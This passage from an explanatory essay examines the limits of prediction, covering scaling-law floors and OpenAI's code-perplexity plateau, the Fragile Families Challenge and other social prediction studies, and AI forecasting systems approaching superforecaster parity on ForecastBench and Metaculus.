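1.69 + x^−0.2 and 1.80 + 0.89·x^−0.245

Between x = 1 and x = 100, both curves fall from 2.69 to 2.09 and never differ by more than about 0.015. Small variations between training runs could hide that gap, even though the curves' floors are 0.11 apart. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) uses the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where several fits are almost equally good. The usual fitting procedure starts a search from each of 4,500 combinations of the five constants and keeps the best result, so it returns a single floor even when others would fit nearly as well.

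Some scaling laws have no floor. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) fits the loss with one term for model size and one for the number of training steps, and both shrink towards zero. The formula described the experiments well enough, but it must fail eventually because text surely has some unpredictability.

The 2020 formula also makes the data term in the Chinchilla law harder to interpret, because the formula has a term for training steps that applies even when the supply of text is unlimited. In the Chinchilla experiments, each model trained on its text once, so more text also meant more training steps, and the fit cannot separate the two effects. Part of the 0.16 might therefore disappear if the model trained on the same text several times, which would take more computation but no new examples.

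To choose between formulas, a researcher can fit each one to the smaller runs and see which best predicts the larger ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests trends over time in the same way, by comparing how well candidate curves predict held-out data. A curve can do well on this test and still have the wrong floor, because the test checks predictions only as far as the held-out data extend. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve with a floor term to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. This is good evidence for the curve up to GPT-4's size, but weak evidence for the value of its floor.

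The steepness of the curve also affects how far a researcher has to scale before a flat result is good evidence of a limit. The published Chinchilla constants imply that doubling the size of a 70-billion-parameter model without adding text lowers the loss by only 0.018 nats, less than 1%. A researcher could easily miss that change and conclude that the model had reached its limit. A tenfold increase in size would remove more than half of the loss due to limited model size.

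### A plateau that ended

OpenAI's models provide a recent example of a slow curve that was not near its floor. In November 2026 Pachocki published the models' log-perplexity on held-out code from the company's codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 nats per token and GPT-4 about 0.91, so the geometric mean of the probabilities they gave to the actual next tokens rose from 37% to 40%.

After that, the scores hardly moved for a long time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A floor fitted to the main models of that period would probably have been near 0.90. But the score started falling again with GPT-5.3, and later models brought it below 0.8.

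GPT-4.5, which was larger than the other models released around that time, had already reached about 0.876 during the flat period, so 0.90 was not the floor.

According to Cotra and Denain, the evaluation organization METR estimates that the decline since early 2026 has been about seven times as fast as before. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten. A scaling law with a floor would not produce this acceleration if computation grew at a steady rate, because the removable part of the loss would shrink by a constant percentage each year and the yearly improvement would get smaller. Something else must have changed, either in the models or in the measurement.

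The simplest explanation, which gw (2026) calls "the null hypothesis to beat" in *gw's Shortform*, is a delayed scale-up. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept improving their methods. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model called Spud as the result of two years of research coming together. Spud dates from around March 2026, which matches the bend. OpenAI could then use the computing capacity it had gained in the meantime for several further steps. By gw's estimate, five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a major training run of three to four months. On this account, ordinary human research and accumulated computing capacity explain most of the change.

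Anthropic's loss curve fits this explanation fairly well. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR suggests the contrast is partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. A company that never stopped scaling would have a smaller backlog. The two companies measured loss on different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

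The training text may also have changed. The philosopher Toby Ord and others have pointed out that recent models learn from more code, which would help them on a test made of code even if they had not improved elsewhere. Ivanov checked for a related problem in models whose weights are public, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Perplexities on code, web text and miscellaneous data correlated strongly, and his results changed little whichever he used. That makes Ord's worry less likely to matter, but Ivanov's sample did not include OpenAI's models.

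Mowshowitz raises doubts about the measurement. The held-out set is small, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer cuts code into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, and the loss per token rises even when the model compresses the code equally well. The change could have hidden some progress during the flat years, but it cannot by itself explain a bend in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

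If the explanation is a backlog of computing power, OpenAI's older models were mainly limited by compute, but if it is a larger share of code in the training text, they had too few relevant examples. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would show whether the 2026 models lie further along the old curve or on a better one. To separate the effects of computation and data, OpenAI would also have to publish results for models of different sizes trained on the same text.

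### What the loss leaves out

Pachocki proposed using loss as one basis for common limits on AI development. In a reply for Anthropic, Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, for example to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Large-scale reinforcement learning has greatly increased what models can do while hardly changing their loss. Kaplan's examples include several OpenAI models, compared on a capability index called AECI.

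| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but a lower index than o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov measured this effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A linear formula using the base model's log-perplexity and the release date predicted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results, with an R² of 0.90. At a fixed log-perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) would have continued without any change in loss. Ivanov doubts that this figure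 applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit on loss led companies to put all their effort into other methods.

The two measures also differ for 2026, with a bend in OpenAI's loss that does not appear in capability indices from Epoch and METR. Techkoll describes a tentative explanation by METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. Log-perplexity scores a model on one token at a time, while most capability tests let it write many tokens before it answers. Models may differ in how well they use those extra tokens, and improving at this can raise test scores while the loss stays almost the same.

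A flat loss curve means the base model's immediate predictions have stopped improving, but the same model might still predict much better if it used more computation before answering. Even a gain from reinforcement learning would not come from computation alone, because the rewards also supply information about which answers were good.

Kaplan also objects that companies could change a model's measured loss by training it or formatting the test differently, and that a limit based on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how loss can fail to reflect ability. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

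### How a diagnosis goes wrong

*Leaked answers* can make missing information look like missing computation. Large models memorize more of their training text than small ones, so if that text included the test cases, scores rise with size even when the inputs contain no information about the outcome. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion of that model, warn that if a test set is too similar to the training data, an algorithm that memorizes better will appear to make the model more intelligent. They prefer to measure loss on the company's internal code because they know it is not public. Ivanov used only text from after every model's training data ended. Added inputs can also leak answers. For example, an article about an election may include the result if it was updated after the vote.

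*Saturated metrics* hide progress. On a multiple-choice question, a model might raise the probability of the right answer from 5% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 35%. Its accuracy on that question stays at zero, but its log loss falls from 4.3 bits to 1.7. A test that every strong model passes also cannot show which of them is better. Log loss avoids both problems but has a milder one. In the Chinchilla example, 1.69 of the 1.94 nats is floor, so a model that halved the other 0.25 would reduce its total loss by only 6%. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* notes that with enough computation, the floor makes up almost the whole loss and every way of training looks equally good.

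Methods can also converge because they share blind spots. Every forecaster without the key answers 0.5 to the encrypted bit. Language models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text, and most are transformers, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent forecasters. It helps to include a method with different weaknesses, such as a search over short programs or an expert who knows facts the models lack.

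Finally, the *measuring instrument* may be noisy or biased. If one record in ten is wrong, an event with a true probability of 0.9 appears in the records only 82% of the time, and the best possible Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.148. A better predictor cannot remove the extra error, because it comes from the records. Recording each outcome more than once exposes this noise if the errors are independent, but not if the instrument makes the same mistake every time. METR's *Notes* describe such a bias in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that uses automatic tests to judge changes to software. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed the tests, so a perfect predictor of the test results would often be wrong about whether a change was good enough to use.

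Such errors can distort an estimate of a level, such as a floor, much more than an estimate of a trend. METR measures a model's time horizon by how long people take to do the tasks it completes with about 50% success. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis without treating those human times as exact. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

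## Life outcomes and popularity: what social prediction shows

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used the same data to predict how the same American teenagers and their families were doing. Researchers who compare different methods on the same data usually try only two or three models.

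The data came from a study that has followed children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents when the child was born and again at ages 1, 3, 5 and 9. They also visited homes, tested the children's vocabulary, and later questioned the children and their teachers. This gave the teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families.

The teams had to predict six outcomes for each family when the child was 15. Two were the child's grade point average (GPA) and "grit", a self-reported measure of perseverance. The others were the household's material hardship, whether it had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken job training. Each team received the outcomes for half the families and used them to build a model for the rest. The organizers kept the final test cases secret until the end,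 so nobody could tune a model to them.

### Four variables against thirteen thousand

Salganik and colleagues report that the best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for GPA, 0.06 for grit, 0.05 for both eviction and job training, and 0.03 for layoff. For GPA, this means the typical (root-mean-square) error was only 10% smaller than predicting the average GPA for every child would give.

The organizers also built a benchmark using linear or logistic regression on just four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and the outcome (or a close proxy) at age 9. This benchmark beat many of the submissions, and the best submissions improved on it only slightly. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* recalculates the R² values for the three yes-or-no outcomes and reports a slightly lower top score for eviction than the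 original.

| Outcome | Share of training families | Four-variable model | Best submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caregiver layoff | 21% | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Job training | 23% | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Eviction | 6% | 0.014 | 0.044 |

The same paper expresses each improvement as the expected winnings of a gambler who has the better forecasts. The best submission's advantage over the four variables is worth about one cent per dollar staked for layoffs, the same as the house's edge in blackjack. It is worth half a cent for evictions and nothing for job training.

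### Why computation was probably not the limit

Some models reproduced the outcomes of their 2,121 training families almost perfectly but scored close to zero on new families. They evidently had enough capacity to store every training case, but they had learned chance details of those families. A larger model trained in the same way could have memorized the same details.

The teams also used very different methods, from short regressions based on sociological theory to large collections of decision trees, but made similar forecasts. Salganik and colleagues report that even the two most divergent submissions for each outcome were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. This similarity partly follows from the low scores, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the teams had found everything there was to find. A well-calibrated forecast with an R² of 0.05 stays close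 to the average, so two such forecasts will be close together even if they rely on entirely different facts.

Averaging the forecasts is a more informative check. If two calibrated GPA forecasts each had an R² of 0.19 and used unrelated information, their average would have an R² of 0.285. The organizers combined submissions and found no substantial improvement, so the teams had extracted much the same information from the survey.

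The project also found that the error depended far more on the family than on the method. If 6% of families face eviction and every team puts each family's risk near 6%, every team has a squared error of about 0.88 for a family that was evicted and 0.004 for one that was not. This difference is enough to explain the pattern, so the pattern does not show that the evicted families were inherently unpredictable.

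The Challenge is good evidence that, for this data set, the methods of 2017 would have gained little from more computation. It is weaker evidence about methods in general, because the teams might all have missed the same patterns, and none of them had a present-day language model, which would add much background knowledge about families and schools. If such a model did better, the improvement would come partly from that extra information.

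The result also does not show that the remaining 77% to 97% of the variation is noise. Sara McLanahan, who led the underlying study, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables, and that it was too early to know which. Some of the unexplained variation may reflect limits of the data. The organizers withheld genetic and geographic data to protect privacy. About 73% of the entries in the table were blank, often because the survey had skipped questions that did not apply. The outcomes were self-reported, and there were only a few thousand families for thirteen thousand variables.

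### What forty families said

Some of the same researchers later interviewed the families to find out what the models had missed. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) conducted 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, the published version of the working paper discussed earlier. They chose many children whose GPA was far above or below the best model's prediction, and some whose GPA it had predicted well.

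Some of the surprises came from events after the last survey used for prediction. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable early childhood, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and usually did well. But in the term for which his GPA was predicted, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games, and his GPA was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother sent him back upstairs.

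In other cases the relevant facts existed by age 9 but the survey did not cover them. Lola, for example, had a GPA of 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. Her mother was involved in illegal activities for a time, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents provided health insurance and an address in a better school's area.

Hennessey's case shows how a question can be too coarse. At age 9 she described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four options. In the interview she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. The model predicted she would have a GPA of 2.71, and hers was 1.25.

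Lundberg and colleagues count all of these as irreducible error, because no method could have recovered the missing facts from the survey. Only some of that error could be intrinsic noise. A more thorough interviewer could have learned about Lola's neighbour or Hennessey's fights, so those were missing inputs. Nobody could have recorded the death of Bella's father in advance, although medical records might have shown a raised risk. Charles's result depended heavily on which term the survey covered, and an average over several years would probably have been easier to predict.

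In the interviews, each family's outcome seemed to have its own causes, such as a landlord who built a home gym for a tenant's son, or a wealthy family in another state that acted as mentors. The interviews therefore turned up no short list of questions that would have fixed the forecasts. A survey that covered all these causes would need even more variables, which would increase learning error, the other part of the error. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the model would still have 500,500 coefficients to estimate from 2,121 families.

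Stories told after an outcome can make it look better explained than it is. Many children lose a parent or have a helpful neighbour, and 40 families are too few to show how much either usually changes a child's grades. As one precaution, the person leading each interview did not know the child's GPA. Even so, the team could identify kinds of missing information from the interviews but could not measure how much of the error each kind causes.

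### Unpredictable from which data?

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Jiani Yan and Charles Rahal object to calling such outcomes unpredictable. They argue that an outcome can be unpredictable only relative to a particular set of information, and that researchers can never know whether they have removed all the error that better data, measurement and models could remove. They worry that if these outcomes are called unpredictable, governments might conclude that early help for struggling families can never be well targeted. Nobody knows what will be measurable in thirty years, and biologists have only recently become able to collect epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes work).

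They also point out that the limit on prediction depends on the question. It is easier to predict how someone will vote in the next election than in the third election from now. Predicting whether someone will have a child is a different task from predicting when they will have one.

The objection is correct, but it affects the Challenge's conclusions less than it may seem. Lundberg and colleagues themselves say that irreducible error depends on the task. Yan and Rahal suggest that life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict, but that is as hard to establish now as the opposite. The useful question is whether richer data have raised the scores.

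*Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays that British children born in 1958 wrote at age 11. From these essays, language models predicted the writers' cognition and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did. An essay contains information that thousands of survey answers may lack. It is also a direct sample of the ability being predicted, so this task is easier than predicting an eviction six years ahead. The essays had existed for decades, so any advantage over older ways of analysing text came from the models' computation and background knowledge, not from new facts about the children.

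Denmark's national registers contain far more cases than any survey. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer called life2vec on dated records of health, jobs, income and addresses for about six million people. It treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. One task was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes was about 0.41, roughly 10% higher than for simpler models using the same registers.

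That margin shows that the simpler models failed to use some of the predictive information in the records, so they were partly compute-limited. But a correlation of 0.41 corresponds to only about 17% of the variation, far too little to predict reliably who will die. Mortality is also a different outcome from school grades or layoffs, so the score cannot show what the registers would have added to the Fragile Families data.

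A fairer comparison would keep the outcome fixed and change only the data, as the Dutch challenge PreFer does. Participants predict which people will have a child between 2021 and 2023, using either a detailed survey of a few thousand people or registers covering the whole population. The survey contains things that registers never record, such as whether someone wants children, while the registers provide many more examples. A difference in scores would indicate whether missing information about each person or too few examples limits prediction of this outcome more.

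Across these studies, having inputs close to the outcome has been more useful than having many inputs. The Challenge's benchmark relied on an earlier measurement of the outcome or a close substitute. Lundberg and colleagues expect life outcomes to be predictable mainly when such a measurement exists or the time horizon is very short. On the betting measure, the best layoff model is worth 1.4 cents per dollar against a forecaster who knows only the base rate, while a standard regression on clinical data about breast cancer is worth 53 cents. The clinical model detects a disease that is already present, whereas the layoff model has to predict something that may not yet have begun.

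### Eight histories for the same songs

Researchers can rerun a small market, which they can't do with a person's life. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, usually known as the Music Lab experiment. They invited 14,341 people to a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

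The site randomly assigned each visitor to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". Visitors in the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Those in a world also saw how often earlier visitors to that world, but not to the others, had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

The worlds produced different hits. The song "Lockdown" by the band 52metro came 26th out of 48 in the independent group, but first in one world and 40th in another. Quality, measured by success in the independent group, still mattered somewhat. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. When the researchers listed songs in order of downloads, which made popularity more prominent, the differences between worlds grew.

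This is the repeated-outcome test that the Fragile Families data could not provide. The songs, the website and the kind of visitor were the same in every world, so a forecaster who knew everything about those would have had to give "Lockdown" the same forecast in each. That forecast would have been badly wrong in at least one world, no matter how much computing power the forecaster had.

The worlds had different visitors, so their results would have varied somewhat even without social influence. To estimate that variation, the researchers split the independent group in two and compared the halves, which differed less than the worlds did. Much of the unpredictability therefore came from people reacting to each other, with a few early downloads leading to more. Someone who knew each visitor's taste and order of arrival might have predicted more, but outside an experiment nobody has that information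 before a song is released.

### How far a tweet spreads

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) looked for the same limit in a real system with far more data. They took 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites, and tried to predict how often users would retweet each one. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. Fewer than 3% of the chains of retweets, called cascades, reached ten users.

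The forecast could use only facts available before the tweet appeared. Many studies of online popularity instead observe the first hours and then predict the total. This works much better because, as the Music Lab experiment suggests, early success leads to later success. But the early retweets are new information that the process itself generates, so they can't help someone decide what to write.

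| Information given to the model | R² |
|---|---|
| Only the content, including how earlier tweets with the same link had done | Below 0.05 |
| Only basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers | Nearly 0.2 |
| Also how the user's earlier tweets had done | 0.42 |
| The same, for the tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

Adding content and topics to the user's record made no appreciable difference. The average number of retweets on the user's past tweets did almost as well alone as all the features together. Martin and colleagues infer that much of the remaining variation comes from randomness in how tweets spread, but they acknowledge that better features or models might still appear.

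The tweet study provides weaker evidence against a compute limit than the Challenge does. A topic model of all the text would have required too much computation, so the study assigned tweets to 100 topics by matching words in the titles of the linked pages. A model that can tell a funny headline from a dull one might predict better from the content. The study also tried fewer kinds of methods than the Challenge's 160 teams did.

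To see what a forecaster with complete knowledge could achieve, they turned to a simulation. They first define "skill" broadly, as every stable quality that affects success, and "luck" as whatever varies independently of it. If the forecaster knows the skill Q exactly, the highest possible R² for success S is

R² = 1 − E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S)

This is 1 if outcomes depend only on skill and 0 if they depend only on luck. The simulation used an artificial network of seven million users. Each product had a fixed reproduction number R, the average number of new people each sharer leads to share it. Because the researchers set these numbers themselves, they could calculate the best possible forecast and then test how forecasts changed as the forecaster knew less.

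When the forecaster had perfect knowledge and all products spread equally well, the best forecast scored much higher than any real model had, probably because cascades then differ mainly in the first user's follower count, which the forecaster knows. But the score fell substantially when products varied even slightly in quality, or when the forecaster's estimate of quality was slightly wrong.

It may seem odd that differences in quality make success harder to predict. A simpler model of contagion, without the network, shows how this can happen. If each person who shares an item inspires a random (Poisson) number of others with average R, the total cascade has

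mean = 1/(1 − R) and variance = R/(1 − R)³

When R = 0.5, the mean and standard deviation of cascade size are both 2. When R = 0.9, the mean is 10 but the standard deviation is 30, because most cascades still end with three people or fewer while a few become huge. If half of all items have each value of R, a forecaster who knows every item's R exactly can explain only about 3% of the variance in cascade size (R² ≈ 0.03). Small errors in R also matter a lot near 0.9, since mistaking 0.9 for 0.95 doubles the forecast.

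Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits are close to the 0.48 they reached with real tweets. The simulation supports this only to the extent that real tweets spread like simulated ones. But it does establish that a forecaster can know every product's quality and still predict its success badly, which the Twitter data could not have shown.

### Predictable averages, unpredictable people

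Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter model that had an R² of only 0.34 for single cascades. Its predictions closely matched the average size of cascades with the same forecast, with an R² of 0.98, because the unusually successful tweets and the failures cancelled out.

Accurate averages alone cannot show that the remaining errors are at least partly random, although Martin and colleagues take them as a sign of this. In the hidden-bit example, a forecaster who cannot see the bit and always answers 50% is also right on average, even though most of the avoidable error comes from not knowing a fact that somebody has stored. The averages do show that a forecaster can be reliable about groups while knowing little about their members. A group forecast may be enough for an AI system that compares two school policies, but a system that advises one family needs an individual forecast,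 and the Challenge suggests that such forecasts will often be wrong.

Language models are fairly good at the group task. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested them on survey experiments, in which researchers show randomly chosen participants different texts and compare the average answers. The first version of the paper, circulated in 2024 as *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, covered 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and more than 100,000 participants. The team described each text to GPT-4, asked how people with various demographic profiles would respond, and averaged the answers.

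The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when the model's training data ended, so its accuracy doesn't seem to depend on having read the published results. GPT-4 predicted the effects better than a sample of ordinary Americans did, and better than earlier models. Larger models thus improved the score here, whereas in the Challenge complex methods did little better than a model using four variables. The newer models had both more compute and more training text, so comparing them with earlier ones can't show how much each contributed.

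The model tended to exaggerate the size of the effects, and a correlation does not measure errors of scale. The model was also much less accurate for very large studies that compare many versions of one intervention, where the differences between versions are smaller.

A forecast of an experiment's average effect reveals little about any one participant. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 0.2 standard deviations. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.045 standard deviations, so the experiment easily detects the effect and can be used to check forecasts of it. But who saw the message explains only 1% of the variation between individuals. Even a perfect forecast of the effect leaves the other 99% unexplained, and reducing that share requires information about the particular person, for example from a long interview.

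## Forecasting world events over weeks and months

Teams in the Fragile Families Challenge could use only what the survey had recorded. Someone forecasting an election or a war can look for more information, such as news, polls and other people's forecasts. But the event happens only once, so nobody can repeat it to measure how much the outcome varies by chance. Researchers instead compare AI systems with the best human forecasters and with market prices, but a system can match either one and still have an error well above the lowest possible.

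### How ForecastBench works

Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks it releases 500 yes-or-no questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from records such as share prices or counts of riots (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a given 30 days than its recent average. The other half are *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date. On the main leaderboard, entrants also see the market's price, which amounts to the traders' probability for the event.

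The human reference is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, 39 of them answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024. Later AI systems answered other questions, which may have been easier or harder. The benchmark therefore adjusts each squared error for the difficulty of the question:

adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − difficulty + average difficulty

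For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market's price. If the market gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the difficulty is 0.01. A forecaster who said 80% has an error of 0.04, which is 0.03 worse than the market. For a dataset question, the benchmark estimates difficulty from the results of everyone who answered it, adjusting for how well they did on other questions. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so comparing them depends on a chain of other models whose questions overlapped.

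### From GPT-4 to likely parity

In October 2025 the superforecasters led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scored 0.101, and GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 0.131. Ordinary members of the public ranked 22nd, down from second a year earlier. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year. If that linear trend continued, the models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

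In March 2026 the leaderboard switched to the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √score). Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard from April, on which the superforecasters scored 70.9 and the best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, scored 67.9.

By July the gap had practically closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that Cassi's system and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above them on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. The institute considers the overall results more consistent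 with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but does not seem to have published any results by early December.

Index values from different dates are hard to compare. Dominus notes that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed. The pool of questions had become harder, which shifted the whole scale.

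### What produced the gains

Forecasting systems combine several ingredients, and most of them change both the computation and the information.

| Ingredient | What it mainly adds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning by the same model | Computation | The question and the news stay the same |
| A newer model | Both | It usually has more training compute and more recent training text |
| News search | Information | It finds facts that are missing from the training text |
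| The market price | Information | It reflects what traders know, though a better reasoner might infer some of this from the news |
| A running summary of the evidence | Computation | It helps the model use what it has found |
| Averaging several runs | Both | It evens out reasoning errors, and different runs find different pages |
| Statistical correction | Mostly computation | It fixes a badly stated probability, using a few past results |
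| Training on past questions | Both | It supplies examples, and learning from them takes compute |

The cleanest evidence on reasoning time comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that holds tournaments for AI systems, or "bots". In spring 2026 it entered 65 bots of its own with the same prompt, and the best of them used the same news service. Scores compare the logarithms of the probabilities that forecasters gave to the actual outcome, so a one-point lead means a probability roughly 1% higher. GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 with high reasoning effort and 6.5 without it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 8.9 with a large reasoning budget and 6.2 without one. More computation seems to help even when the model and the news stay the same, but the uncertainty intervals around these scores overlap widely.

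Information makes a larger difference, at least for models that start with very little. ForecastBench gives some models no access to news and runs them twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. Dominus found that their median index on market questions was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. This is equivalent to a fall in Brier score from about 0.235 to 0.102. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' own reasoning made their forecasts worse.

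Forecast accuracy also depends on search. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents search the news independently and use what they find to decide what to look up next. In a live test on 64 open markets, the system had a Brier score of 0.100. Without search, its score was about 3.6 times as high, which is worse than always answering 50%.

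Some errors come from failing to combine evidence the forecaster already has, rather than from missing news. The system in Murphy's paper, BLF, keeps a running summary with a probability, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions. One test question asked whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. BLF made five attempts, with an average forecast of 57%. In one attempt, the forecast was 65% until the last step. The model then combined two earlier findings, that the site seemed to use old static pages and that someone had to edit its map images by hand, and lowered its forecast to 28% without another search. The site did not change the name in time, so this last revision improved the forecast through computation alone.

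Murphy tested the running summary by removing it and leaving the search tools in place. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, the summary raised the overall index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4. The summary may also have led to better search queries, in which case part of the gain came from information. In a more formal version, the model rated how well each search result fitted a yes or a no, and a program applied Bayes' rule. This did worse than letting the model update its forecast directly.

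Averaging several attempts improved both systems' forecasts. Alur and colleagues found that a model asked to merge the forecasts did worse than a simple average because it gave too much weight to outliers. The model beat the average when it could run further searches to settle disagreements. In preliminary tests, Murphy found that a similar method did worse than simple averaging, so the benefit may depend on the system or the questions.

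The AIA report also found that language models are too cautious, for example giving a 60% probability to an event whose true chance is 85%. A standard correction, Platt scaling, pushes such forecasts away from 50%. A simple version raises the odds to the power of 1.5, which turns 4 to 1 (80%) into 8 to 1 (89%). Murphy found no clear overall gain from such a correction with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the newer model may need it less.

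Training on outcomes is difficult because a single outcome gives little information about the event's probability. For events with a true chance of 70%, it takes about 84 outcomes to estimate that chance with a standard error of five percentage points. A single market price that is typically off by five points gives as much information. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better results from training on the prices of busy markets than from training on outcomes, and it attributes the weaker results of earlier attempts to noise in the outcomes. However, a model trained on market prices may also learn the market's mistakes.

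### Is the parity real?

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from one round in 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It cites experiments in which teams did better than individuals. It also notes that some "market questions", such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, need little political judgement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute itself acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

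Metaculus avoids relying on an old baseline by recruiting ten professional forecasters, called Pros, for each comparison. In spring 2026 they answered 99 of the bots' questions, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score of the team of top bots against the team of Pros for each season.

| Season | Bots' score against the Pros |
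|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%, far too small to be statistically significant. This is the best evidence that the near-parity on ForecastBench is not just a result of its old baseline. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. The team score combines separate forecasts, so Good Judgment's point about forecasters who discuss their reasoning still partly stands.

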